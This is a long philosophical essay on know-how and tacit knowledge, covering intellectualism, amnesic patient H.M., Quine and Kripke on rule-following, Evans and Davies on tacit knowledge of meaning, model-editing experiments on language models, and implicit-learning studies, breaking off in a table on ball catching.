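Critics have argued that know-how cannot be knowledge of facts, because people can state the facts they know but often cannot explain their skills. Intellectualists deny that people can always state the facts they know. Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1968 that explaining is itself a skill, and that dogs and small children know how to do many things they cannot explain.

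*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who fights left-handers very well but cannot describe how. He can still swing his fists and say "this is how you fight a southpaw". If saying "this" while showing what he means counts as stating what he knows, then he can state it. If it does not, then much ordinary factual knowledge cannot be stated either. For example, someone who sees the edge of a mysterious object may know that *this thing* is partly hidden, but have no other way to say which thing they mean.

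Pointing does not always work. On any one occasion the boxer may use only part of his method, so "this" may fail to pick out the rest. But intellectualists have a more general reply, that saying something is just one way of using information. Robert Stalnaker describes knowledge of facts as having information and being able to use it to guide action. Two of Wittgenstein's examples support the intellectualists' reply. It would be odd to know the height of Mont Blanc and be unable to say it, but not odd to know how a clarinet sounds and be unable to say that.

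Ball players put more strain on this idea. When they catch a ball, their eyes jump ahead to where it is going, though they believe that they watch it the whole way. Intellectualists can answer that the players also believe, in a less demanding sense, that what they do is a way to catch the ball, because they are disposed to act as if it were. (What skilled people report, and whether reporting helps them, is a matter for experiment.)

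The reply is consistent, but it changes what the theory requires. If a belief can be a disposition, and someone can have it while sincerely denying the belief, then a person can know a fact without being able to recognise it as true. This form of intellectualism does not require the performer to have *explicit* knowledge, and it differs from Ryle's view on what kind of state guides a skilled action.

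### Skills that come in degrees

Ryle thought that facts and skills also differ in how people learn them. A teacher can tell someone a fact in a moment, and the listener either knows it afterwards or does not. People learn skills gradually, and one person can know how to do something better than another.

Pavese replied in 2017 that knowledge of facts can also come in degrees when the facts answer a question. A host who can name half of the guests partly knows who came to the party. A detective may know a better answer than a constable to "who was in the house?" A learner might know part of the answer to "how could I swim?" and take months to learn the rest, because each part has to be in a practical form.

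This account works well for a swimmer who has learned the arm stroke but not yet the breathing, and less well for one who makes the same stroke for years, more smoothly and consistently each season. Stanley and Krakauer accept that such improvement may not be an increase in knowledge. They call it *motor acuity* and compare it with getting better at seeing which way a line slopes.

### Can automatic mechanisms end the regress?

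If people don't have to consult the facts they know, something else must apply the right fact at the right time. In *Know How* (2011), Stanley argues that automatic mechanisms do this. These mechanisms are not themselves intelligent, so they need no further knowledge to guide them, which ends the regress.

Ellen Fridland objects in *Problems with Intellectualism* (2013) that this cannot give an intellectualist account of skilled action, however one divides skills into propositions. Small's example of a door helps to show why. A woman who wants a door open knows that she could turn the knob with either hand, kick the door, press a button or order a subordinate to open it. Knowing that these are all ways for her to open it does not explain why she sensibly chooses one, or how well she carries it out. Someone who does not know her own strength might turn the knob, as planned, and rip it off.

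If an intellectualist describes each way of performing an action in such detail that nothing is left to do well or badly in carrying it out, then the skilled person knows an enormous number of ways, and all the intelligence lies in choosing between them. If the descriptions are more general, much of the intelligence lies in how she carries out the one she chooses. In both cases, the automatic mechanisms are responsible for intelligence that the known facts were supposed to explain.

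Stanley replies that a mechanism can bring up a piece of knowledge well or poorly, but not intelligently or stupidly. Weatherson disagrees in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*. It is stupid to forget a friend's birthday, for example, even though people do not decide to forget. Or suppose someone asks Suzy whether a party will go well. Parties that Jack attends rarely do, but Suzy remembers that he is away in Ohio and says yes. It was smart of her to think of Jack, and it would have been stupid to spend the time worrying about an alien invasion, but she need not have decided to think about either.

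In Weatherson's other cases, people have the right knowledge but cannot use it. Alice has bought video equipment that barely works. She knows that the money she spent is no reason to keep it, but she cannot stop that money from influencing her deliberation. Bob is stuck on a puzzle about functions. He knows that restating such a puzzle in terms of whole numbers can help, and would say so at once if asked, but it does not occur to him. Learning a further fact about what is relevant would not help either of them, because they already know what is relevant.

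Tanney takes the objection further, arguing that once intellectualists make the process mechanical, it is no longer clear that they are describing thinking, which people do carefully or carelessly. This seems too strong. To explain a skill, any account must end in parts that lack the skill, just as a chess player's nerve cells do not play chess. A mechanical last step is therefore not a flaw in the account.

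Fridland's narrower objection still holds. The regress can end in a mechanism, but if that mechanism also selects the facts and controls the details of the movement, the facts explain only part of the skill. Ryle's defenders also have a problem to solve. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, observes that an account of know-how has to meet two demands that are hard to reconcile, one about skill and the other about rationality. A habit can be as reliable as a skill, so Ryle needed to say how skill differs from habit. His answer was that skilled people heed what they are doing, but he did not say how heeding controls the details of a movement.

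### H.M. and the mirror

In the early 1950s a surgeon removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of a man with severe epilepsy, known as H.M. Afterwards he could not form new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner then asked him to trace a star in pencil while seeing it only in a mirror.

The test is hard because pushing the pencil away from the body looks in the mirror like pulling it closer. In the usual version, which *Unwrapping the mirror tracing task* describes, the star has a double outline, and the person has to draw between the two lines. The tester times the drawing and counts each crossing of a line as an error.

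The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on knowledge-how reports that H.M., a patient with amnesia, improved at a motor task over ten trials. Stanley and Krakauer add that he improved over three days, although each day he did not remember the task or find it familiar. Other patients with amnesia have also learned motor skills. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* describes an experiment in which nine patients and nine controls had to keep a stylus on a metal target on a turntable spinning at 45 revolutions per minute. Both groups learned the task and kept the skill.

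Anti-intellectualists have built an argument on H.M.:

1. The brain has one memory system for facts and a separate one for procedures.
2. Motor skill depends entirely on the procedural system.
3. All knowledge of facts depends on the other.
4. So some know-how requires no knowledge of facts.

Stanley and Krakauer deny the second premise, because someone told H.M. what to do before each attempt and he used that knowledge while he had it. They compare him with patients in a 2010 study by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who also got better at using unfamiliar tools from day to day, but only if someone explained the tools again every day. We would not consider a tennis player skilled if someone had to explain before each match what a racket was for.

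Stanley and Krakauer think that a skill combines acuity with knowledge of what to do, and that H.M. gained only the acuity. Like Aristotle, they hold that a skilled person can make mistakes on purpose, as a good archer can choose to miss. They think this is possible because skilled people know what they could do to begin, such as fitting an arrow to the bow. Someone whose only gain is sharper eyesight knows nothing comparable, and cannot choose what to see.

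H.M. clearly needed some facts to start. But he had the same instruction to trace the star on the first day as on the third, so it cannot explain why he did better on the third. Something else had changed, which he could not have reported and nobody had told him. Stanley and Krakauer can decline to call it skill, but that is mostly a decision about the word. In *Knowledge and skill*, van Dijk and Bongers (2013) suspect a deeper problem, that Stanley and Krakauer make skill depend on knowledge only after treating the two as separate kinds of thing.

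"Acuity" may not describe H.M.'s progress very well either. When people's movements miss a target, an automatic process adjusts the next movement to reduce the error they saw. In a mirror the error appears reversed, so the adjustment can increase it. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, a 2021 experiment, cites evidence that this process still adjusts movements in the wrong direction after a few days of mirror training, and asks how H.M. managed the task at all. In its own trials, this adjustment shrank slowly with practice, with large differences between people. So H.M. may have learned something other than greater precision, but no one has established what it was.

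Pavese offers intellectualists another way to explain H.M.'s improvement. The procedural system may itself contain practical representations, which break a movement down into basic operations without using concepts. His improvement would then involve representations, but it is less clear whether they would amount to knowledge of facts, since he could neither state them nor use them for anything except moving his hand.

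### What each view demands of the performer

Only the intellectualist legend requires the performer to consult anything before acting. The other views differ on what skilled action requires instead.

| View | What the performer needs | Must the performer be able to state it? |
|---|---|---|
| The intellectualist legend | To consider a suitable proposition before each intelligent act | Yes, at least inwardly |
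| Stanley and Williamson | To know, of some way of doing the task, that it is a way for them to do it, and to think of that way practically | No |
| Pavese | The same knowledge, in the form of instructions that end in operations the performer can carry out | No |
| Stanley and Krakauer | Knowledge of what to do, together with an acuity that is not knowledge | No, though pointing and saying "this" may be enough to state it |
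| Ryle | A trained capacity to act well and to pay heed while acting | No, though in principle someone could state the reasons for the success |
| Ability alone, which few philosophers now defend | To succeed reliably on trying, as Susie does | No |

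## When does a rule that nobody can state explain what a performer does?

If people can be guided by a rule they cannot state, an observer cannot identify it by asking them. Watching them may not be enough either, because different rules can produce the same behaviour. Philosophers took up this problem in the 1960s, when the linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that everyone who speaks a language knows its grammar, including rules they have never heard of.

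In one of Chomsky's examples, English speakers turn "The man is happy" into a question. They might be moving the first "is" to the front, or the "is" of the main clause. Both rules give "Is the man happy?" But with "The man who is tall is happy", moving the first "is" gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which nobody says. Speakers reliably move the other "is", even if they don't know what a main clause is.

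The longer sentence eliminates one of the rules, but it does not show that speakers *know* the other. Perhaps a grammar only describes speakers, as equations describe a cyclist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* makes this comparison.

### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two English grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. One school in Denmark teaches boys English with an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, another uses a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* what every boy says, because both describe it correctly. But each grammar *guides* only the boys who learned it, because a grammar guides speech only if it helps cause it. Both grammars also fit native speakers of English, and Quine thought that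 neither guides them.

For Quine, a rule guides someone only if they know it and can state it. Chomsky needed rules that guide people who cannot state them. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could show that speakers were following one grammar rather than another that allowed all the same sentences.

Suppose one grammar divides "Jane reads novels" into "Jane" and "reads novels", and another divides it into "Jane reads" and "novels". Asking English speakers which division is real would not help, because linguists do not yet know what would make either one real. Quine suggested looking instead at which changes speakers are willing to make to a sentence. For example, they accept "Jane reads novels and so does Tom", where "does" replaces "reads novels", and English has no equally handy word to replace "Jane reads". This is some evidence for the first division, but a determined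 critic could devise two new grammars that both fit this evidence.

Jerry Fodor argued in 1968 that if the best simulation of how people tie their shoelaces is a robot that runs through certain instructions, then people tacitly know those instructions, because like effects have like causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it odd to draw a conclusion about a person from a fact about a robot. The difficulty is clearer in the case of Quine's schools, because two robots, each programmed with one of the grammars, would speak the same English. Fodor would need some other reason to call one of them the better simulation.

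In 1982, Saul Kripke drew on Wittgenstein to pose a sharper version of the puzzle. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. Perhaps by "plus" they had always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. All their earlier sums fit both rules. Unlike Quine's two grammars, which always give the same results, these rules give different answers to 68 + 57, and Kripke argued that no fact about the person settles which one they meant. Their disposition to say 125 does not settle what they *ought* to say, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. The tests that philosophers have proposed since then help more with Quine's question than with Kripke's, because they may reveal which mechanism produces someone's answers,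 but not which of the answers are mistakes.

### Ten names and ten predicates

Gareth Evans, an Oxford philosopher, took up Quine's challenge in 1981 with a language small enough to work through completely. It has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out two theories of what these sentences mean. One is simply a list. Its 100 entries include "'Fa' is true if and only if John is bald". The other theory works out the meaning of each sentence from its words:

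1. The name "a" stands for John.
2. The predicate "F" applies to something if and only if it is bald.
3. A sentence that joins a name to a predicate is true if and only if the predicate applies to whatever the name stands for.
4. So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

This word-by-word theory has 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and the rule in line 3 for combining them. It gives all 100 sentences the same meanings as the list does, so nothing a competent speaker says could fit one theory and not the other.

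Evans proposed that the two theories imply different internal states in the speaker. If the list describes a speaker's tacit knowledge, the speaker has 100 separate states, each responsible for understanding one sentence. If the word-by-word theory describes it, the speaker has 20 states, one for each word. Understanding a sentence then involves two of them, and each state is used in understanding ten sentences.

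The two kinds of speaker would learn and forget differently. Suppose both have met only the 19 sentences that contain "a" or "F" (ten contain "a", ten contain "F", and "Fa" contains both). The learner with a state for each word has met all 20 words and can understand the other 81 sentences on first hearing them, while the learner with a state for each sentence cannot understand any of those 81.

| | A state for each sentence | A state for each word |
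|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 100 | 20 |
| Sentences understood after learning those with "a" or "F" | 19 | 100 |
| Sentences lost if one state fails | 1 | 10 |
| Sentences lost if the states for "a" and "F" both fail | Does not arise | 19 |

Evans thought that a good enough account of the brain would show which description was right. Wright disagrees because he thinks scientists would first need the patterns of learning and loss to decide which events in the brain to count as a single state.

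### Forgetting is not enough

Martin Davies, who developed Evans's idea, saw that patterns of loss could be misleading. He imagined a speaker who has memorised all 100 sentences as a list, but whose brain stores them in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, one for the rows and one for the columns. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences with the name "a" at once, as if they had forgotten a word. But the speaker never had separate knowledge of that word, and the failed supply has nothing to do with what the cells contain.

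Davies therefore added a test of how people change their minds. Suppose this speaker learns that "a" stands for Jane, not John. The nutrients will not correct all ten cells, so the speaker has to revise their understanding of each sentence separately. Someone with a single state for "a" can make one change that revises their understanding of all ten sentences.

The revisions speakers make can even distinguish between two theories that both derive the meanings of sentences from the meanings of words. A variant of Evans's theory replaces the general rule for combining words with instructions in each predicate's axiom, so it has 20 axioms instead of 21. Davies asks in the title of his 1987 paper whether this five per cent difference can matter. Suppose speakers discover that joining a name to a predicate describes how things used to be, so that "Fa" means that John *was* bald. Someone with the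 general rule has to revise only that rule, while someone with the variant has to revise all ten predicate axioms.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosophical blog post, objects that Davies wants the shared cause to be sensitive to information but does not fully explain what would make it so. Some mechanism as mindless as the nutrients might therefore produce the right pattern of revision too. The worry is fair, but such a mechanism would have to apply the news about Jane to exactly the ten sentences it affects, and it is hard to see what more a state would have to do to count as holding information about a name.

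Wright has a different objection. Someone who accepts all the evidence could keep the list as their theory of what the sentences mean, and separately claim that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence with "a" in it. That claim is about causes and doesn't mention John, so Wright asks why we should credit the speaker with an axiom about what "a" stands for. The philosopher Alexander Miller replied that a theory is a theory of meaning if the evidence constrains it to deliver the right meanings.

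The list is an attractive alternative partly because the language is so small. Nobody could write out a list for English, which has no longest sentence, so a theorist would need axioms for words just to say what the sentences mean. That would not prove that speakers have the axioms in them. But the axioms help to explain what a speaker does, as well as describe it, if the causes inside the speaker divide up exactly as the axioms do and changing one cause alters the meanings that depend on the corresponding axiom.

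### Between conformity and explicit representation

In 1990 Davies set out three conditions that any system, including a neural network, must meet to have tacit knowledge of a rule. Céline Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, explains them in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* using an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

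- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something. In this network they do, because they are words about landmarks and cities.
- *Causal systematicity*: when several responses share a pattern of meaning, a single internal mechanism helps to produce all of them. Davies called this mechanism a *causal common factor*. The network would need one for its answers about the Eiffel Tower and another for its answers about the Brandenburg Gate.
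- *Syntactic structure*: inputs with the same meaning share some physical property, and that property engages the mechanism. (Davies's use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.) For example, a certain unit might be active whenever the input mentions the Eiffel Tower.

A network that had memorised every sentence separately could give the same answers without meeting the condition of causal systematicity. Researchers could test for this by altering the suspected mechanism. All the answers about the Eiffel Tower should change if there is a common factor, but only one should if the network has memorised the sentences.

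The conditions require more than conformity, which Quine called "fitting". Budding mentions a picture classifier that Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues studied in 2019. It correctly labelled pictures of horses, so it conformed to the rule that a horse should get the label "horse". But for some of the pictures it was responding to a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training data, so the rule fitted those answers without guiding them.

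The conditions also require less than explicit representation, since the system does not have to look up a stored statement of the rule. They define the middle ground that Quine thought Chomsky had left unexplained, and they specify what evidence would show that a system occupies it.

Davies doubted that neural networks could have the causal systematicity that tacit knowledge of a rule requires. A classical program uses the same symbol for coffee every time, but a network with *distributed* representations uses a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have no property in common, nothing guarantees that they engage the same mechanism, so the network lacks syntactic structure and therefore causal systematicity. Davies allowed only that descriptions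 of such a network's tacit knowledge might be approximately true.

Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models turn each word into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that it is enough for similar inputs to be close together, because the network can then process them in the same way.

Suppose a network represents "coffee" as (0.9, 0.1) in one sentence and (0.8, 0.2) in another, and "car" as (0.1, 0.9). A unit with weights 1 and −1 computes totals of 0.8 and 0.6 for the two mentions of "coffee" and −0.8 for "car". It outputs zero for "car" because that total is negative, but it responds to both mentions of "coffee" even though their numbers differ.

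The two coffees both switch on this unit, but that shared property isn't enough to satisfy Davies's original condition. Any inputs that engage the same mechanism share the property of engaging it, so if that counted, syntactic structure would add nothing to causal systematicity. Budding's version at least includes a separate claim, that the inputs are close together before they reach the mechanism.

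She may even concede more than she has to. A language model normally starts from the same list of numbers for "coffee" wherever the word occurs, and later layers change that list according to context. Paraphrases are a harder case, since "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built" have few words in common. Only experiments can show whether a network handles such paraphrases through one mechanism.

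### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Kevin Meng and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2022 to find where a language model stores a fact and then change it, but Budding uses the results as evidence for tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

To find where the model stored the fact, the researchers used a method called *causal tracing*. They gave the model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and disturbed its activations until it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back. The most important activations were in the middle layers, in parts of the network called MLP modules.

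Meng and colleagues proposed that each of these modules works as a lookup table. It receives a list of numbers that represents the subject, called the *key*, and returns another list, called the *value*, that represents something about the subject. Their editing method, *rank-one model editing*, changes a module's weights so that the same key produces a new value.

The simplest version of such an edit takes one line of algebra. If W is the module's table of weights, k the key and v the value, then v = Wk. To get a new value v* from the same key, replace W with

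W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (k·k)

Here k·k is the sum of the squares of the numbers in the key. If some other key x now arrives, the module's output changes by (v* − v) multiplied by (k·x)/(k·k), which measures how far x overlaps with k. A paraphrase with an overlap of 0.9 gets 90 per cent of the change, and a sentence about London Bridge with an overlap of 0.05 gets 5 per cent. (The method that Meng and colleagues used also takes account of the other keys that the module commonly receives, so as to disturb them less.)

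After an edit, they measured *generalisation*, which is how often the new answer also appears when the request is worded differently, and *specificity*, which is how often unrelated answers stay the same. If an edit replaced a perfect causal common factor, both would be 100 per cent. Budding reports that generalisation was high and specificity relatively high, but neither was perfect. In her example, a network edited only to place the tower in Berlin writes that someone walking to it will pass the Brandenburg Gate.

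These edits are closer to Davies's test of revision than to damage. Meng and colleagues put in new content, which then appeared in other sentences where it was relevant, whereas a failure of the nutrient supply would only remove a group of answers.

But the edits do not establish everything Davies's conditions require. As the formula shows, a change spreads to a paraphrase if its key overlaps with the original key. High generalisation is therefore good evidence that differently worded requests produce similar keys at the module, which is what Budding's weakened version of syntactic structure requires. It is weaker evidence that a single mechanism had been producing "Paris" before the edit. The network might have had several ways to produce that answer, and the edit might have added a new and stronger one. To rule this out, researchers would also need to disable the suspected mechanism without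 replacing it and see whether all the old answers disappeared together.

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where causal tracing had located the fact. Researchers therefore cannot work out the best place to change a fact from where it seems to be. Budding suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers, since networks often do the same work more than once. Another possible explanation is that an edit in a later layer overrides an answer the network has already retrieved.

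Hase's result counts more against the idea that each fact is stored in one place than against tacit knowledge. Evans and Davies required a shared cause, which can be spread out. But the cause must be separate enough from others that researchers can change it alone. Single units in these networks are often involved in many unrelated tasks, which may be why some edits change answers they shouldn't affect.

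Meng's team studied GPT-J, an early and fairly small language model. Budding thinks it reasonable to assume that later models also have tacit knowledge, since they perform so much better. Quine's schoolboys are a reason for caution, because better answers show only that a model's behaviour fits the rule better. To learn what guides the later models, researchers would have to repeat the interventions on them. Success with new sentences is still some evidence against mere memorisation, because a network that had only memorised its training text would fail on them, just as the learner with a list fails on Evans's other 81.

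The Eiffel Tower's location is also an odd example of a rule that nobody can state, because everyone can state it, and so can the model. Whether knowledge is tacit in Davies's sense depends on how the network holds it, so a system can have tacit knowledge and still be able to state it. Grammar would be a closer match for Chomsky's original claim.

Budding does consider mechanisms that are harder to describe. Some are tacit only because finding out what they represent takes special tools and a lot of interpretation. Others might guide a system's behaviour although no one could say, even in principle, what they represent. She adds that whether a mechanism can be described depends partly on the describer's concepts, since a technical vocabulary may capture a structure that everyday words cannot. Davies's conditions apply in both cases, because they require the inputs and outputs, but not the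 mechanism between them, to have meanings.

Researchers could then discover that one mechanism underlies a hundred answers, and predict which of them would change together, without being able to say what the mechanism represents. That would explain why the answers change together, but not why they are right or what the network would do with a new kind of question.

### Is it knowledge?

Many philosophers would deny that meeting these conditions amounts to knowing anything. Stephen Stich listed some ordinary features of knowing a fact in a 1971 passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. People who know a fact have usually thought about it at some time, will state it if someone asks and they want to be truthful, and can at least understand a statement of it. Speakers can rarely do any of this with the rules of their grammar, and most lack the concepts linguists use to write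 those rules down.

Evans, who kept the term "tacit knowledge", agreed that it was a different kind of state from belief. We might say that a rat believes a food is poisonous if it avoids the food after being ill from eating it, but avoiding the food is all the rat can do. A person with this belief can use it in many ways, depending on what else they believe and want. They may keep the food from their family, take a little every day to build up resistance, or serve it to an enemy. Wright thinks this argument is probably decisive, and adds that if the rat started moving the food to a rival's feeding place, we might begin to take talk of its beliefs seriously.

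Tacit knowledge of grammar looks more like the rat's state than the person's. Speakers use it only to produce and understand sentences, and they cannot combine it with other beliefs to draw new conclusions. John Campbell objected that some real knowledge, such as knowing the plot of *Bleak House*, also has few uses. Wright replied that what someone does with the plot still depends on their other beliefs and desires. For example, a reader might keep the ending from a friend who is halfway through.

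In 1969, Thomas Nagel offered a way to defend Chomsky. A patient in psychoanalysis may come to recognise a buried belief as their own, rather than merely infer it from their behaviour. Nagel thought that speakers have the same experience when someone shows them an accurate statement of a grammatical rule they have followed for years. If so, it seems natural to say they knew the rule all along. Stich replied that this may happen with a few simple rules, but that most are far too abstract and technical for speakers to recognise in this way. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* makes the same point about formal theories of meaning, which ordinary speakers do not recognise as something they already knew.

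Ernest LePore's argument for linguistic knowledge starts from everyday behaviour instead. Arabella shouts "It's almost midnight!" and Cinderella starts to run. To explain why she runs, we have to suppose she believes the sentence means that it is almost midnight. If she knew no English, she could hear the same words, trust Arabella completely and stay where she was. This belief passes Evans's test easily, since she could also use it to translate for a friend or to deceive her stepsisters.

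But the argument applies only to the meanings of whole sentences. In Evans's toy language, it would justify crediting speakers with the 100 results that both theories share, but not with the axioms of either. A speaker of that language with 20 suitable internal states would understand new sentences whether or not those states were beliefs. The ability to understand new sentences therefore doesn't show that people derive the meanings from beliefs about the words, although some philosophers argue that they must.

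According to the blog post, tacit knowledge of a theory of meaning "isn't any form of knowledge", because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons, justification or concepts. Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton are also among the critics Budding cites on whether "knowledge" is the right word. Thornton reserves "tacit knowledge" for practical knowledge that involves concepts and is specific to a situation. This could include a cook's grasp of when a sauce is ready, but it excludes grammatical rules that mean nothing to the speaker.

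Language models complicate this dispute because the facts in them are less isolated than grammar is in people. The edited network combined the tower's new location with what it had learned about Berlin to describe a walk, though nobody had edited anything about the walk. By Evans's standard, this use of the fact is more like belief than a speaker's use of a rule of syntax is. But the network only continued a text, and Evans's test also requires desires that could lead to different uses of the same belief. The editing experiments provide no evidence about whether the network had such desires.

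A more serious problem with the word "knowledge" is that only truths can be known. Nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, because it isn't. But the edited network meets Davies's conditions as well as it did before, since its answers about the tower still have meanings and a common cause. The conditions are therefore not enough for knowledge. At most they define a way of holding information, which may be true or false. Calling it knowledge would also require truth and probably some kind of justification.

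Chomsky came to think that little depended on the word "know", and offered "cognize" to readers who disliked it. Budding likewise sets aside whether language models have knowledge in any stronger sense, and relies only on the causal claim. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain or change what a network does, since an edit has the same effects whatever we call the state it changes. But this approach leaves open whether the network, or a native speaker, deserves credit for knowing the rule.

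## What can skilled people report about what they do, and does it help them?

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber gave people a small artificial language and asked what they knew about it. His experiment began the study of *implicit learning*, in which people learn the structure of something without necessarily meaning to, and then find it hard to say what they have learned.

### Letters with a hidden grammar

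Reber's grammar was a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Anyone who follows the arrows from the start to an exit spells out a grammatical string, such as MVT, MTTV or VXVRXR. The subjects memorised some of these strings without knowing about the diagram. Reber then told them that the order of the letters followed rules, and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed those rules. Guessing would have got half of them right. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, report that the subjects sorted 79 per cent of 44 strings correctly, while Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, put the score at 69 per cent. Either score shows that the subjects had learned something, yet they could not report the rules.

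Reber concluded that the participants had worked out the rules unconsciously. Shanks and St. John replied that such an experiment must meet two criteria to show unconscious learning. Under the *information criterion*, the knowledge the experimenter asks about must be the knowledge that produces the behaviour. Under the *sensitivity criterion*, the questions must bring out everything relevant that the person consciously knows.

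An older experiment shows how easily the first condition can fail. In the 1950s psychologists asked people to say any words that came to mind, and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. The speakers began to produce more plurals, apparently without knowing why. In 1961 Dulany found that the speakers believed the murmur rewarded them for staying with the same kind of thing. Someone who heard it after "emeralds" went on to "rubies", which is also a plural. The experimenters had missed this belief because they were asking about something else.

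Reber's subjects may also have known something simpler than the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, trained people on whole strings and then showed them separate pairs of letters. Of the 25 pairs from training, people judged only three to be less familiar than any new pair. They were also good at rejecting strings that contained a forbidden pair, but much worse at rejecting strings with permitted pairs in a forbidden order. In Quine's terms, their judgements roughly fitted the grammar but were largely guided by familiar pairs of letters.

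Knowledge of letter pairs does not explain everything people learn. People trained on letters can judge sequences of musical tones built on the same grammar about five percentage points better than chance, although tunes contain no letter pairs. Shanks and St. John accept that these people had learned something abstract, but suspect that it was simple enough to report, for example that the first two symbols are never the same.

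How much people can report can depend on how they are asked. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) asked people to write down the rules or strategies they had used, then simulated how well someone would do by following them. The simulated score was 53 per cent, while the people themselves had scored 63 per cent. But when the researchers showed them the beginning of a letter string and asked which letters could come next, their answers showed enough knowledge to account for their full performance.

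Dienes and Berry moved the argument to what people know about their own knowledge. In one experiment they describe, people who believed they were literally guessing still sorted strings better than chance. These guesses made up about a third of all answers. In another experiment, people who had memorised the strings were as accurate as people who had looked for rules, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.20 for the memorisers, compared with 0.54 for the others. The memorisers were worse at telling when they were using what they knew.

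The weakness of this reply is that "guessing" may cover a faint hunch that someone is too cautious to mention. Small experiments have a similar problem, because they can miss awareness that people do have. *Underpowered Samples, False Negatives, and Unconscious Learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2016) reviewed 73 studies in which people searched a screen for a target and got faster when an arrangement was repeated. Researchers had usually reported that people could not recognise the repeated arrangements, but the pooled recognition tests showed a small, clear effect of about 0.3 standard deviations.

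The strongest claim, that people learn such patterns with no awareness of them at all, has not held up well. The evidence does support the weaker claim that people who can pick the right letter from a list, or find one pair more familiar than another, often cannot explain their judgements to somebody else. Being able to explain is what most people have in mind when they ask whether a performer knows how something is done.

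### The sugar factory

Donald Broadbent and Dianne Berry used a task in which people had to control something. Each subject ran a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ, and tried to hold production at a target. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation behind the simulation:

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

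Here W is the workforce in hundreds, and P is the output in thousands of tons, which the program keeps between 1 and 12. The output therefore depends on the previous output as well as on the workforce. If the factory has just made 5,000 tons, 700 workers will produce the target of 9,000. But a manager who then reasonably keeps 700 workers will get 5,000 again, then 9,000, and so on. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also raises or lowers the output by 1,000 tons at random.

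Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling a system but no better at answering written questions about it. Instruction improved their answers but not their control. When Berry and Broadbent asked people how they had controlled the system, some said they were "unable to put it into words". People who controlled the system better were worse at answering the questions, which encouraged the idea that the mind has two ways of learning that interfere with each other.

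Buchner and colleagues had a simpler explanation. A manager who soon reaches the target and stays there sees fewer of the factory's possible changes of state than one who keeps missing it, and so would be less prepared for questions about changes drawn from the whole system. They tested this on 38 students in Bonn, who were on target in an average of 7.6 of their first 30 turns and 9.1 of the next 30, an improvement too small to be statistically reliable. The students answered about 5 of 12 questions correctly, compared with 3 at most for random choices. As predicted, the better managers had seen fewer different changes, and people who had seen more of them answered more questions correctly, although a second experiment showed that the effect depends on the conditions.

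The questionnaire had therefore failed the information criterion. It asked about parts of the factory that a good manager had never needed to visit.

Shanks and St. John suggested that a better test would be to have each person instruct a partner and measure the partner's performance. Stanley and colleagues had already done this with the sugar factory in 1989. After every ten turns, they asked people to explain aloud how to do the task, and they gave partners a transcript to follow. Dienes and Berry report that the instructions helped partners only if they came from about four blocks of turns after the speaker's own performance had improved, so people could run the factory better before they could usefully explain how.

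### Keeping an eye on the ball

A skill that people have practised since childhood gives a cleaner test, provided that researchers know what information people use to perform it. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, chose catching a ball that comes straight towards the catcher, because earlier research had established that people use the angle of their gaze to decide whether to move forwards or back.

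Suppose that a ball starts at the height of the catcher's eyes and would hit them in the eye after T seconds. If we ignore air resistance, it approaches at a steady speed u. After t seconds it is still u(T − t) away, and its height above eye level is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The tangent of the gaze angle α is the height divided by the distance, so (T − t) cancels out:

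tan α = gt / 2u

The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate until the ball arrives, while the angle grows more and more slowly. The table shows this for a throw from 8 metres that takes one second.

| Seconds after the throw | Ball's height above the eyes | Distance from the catcher | Angle of gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
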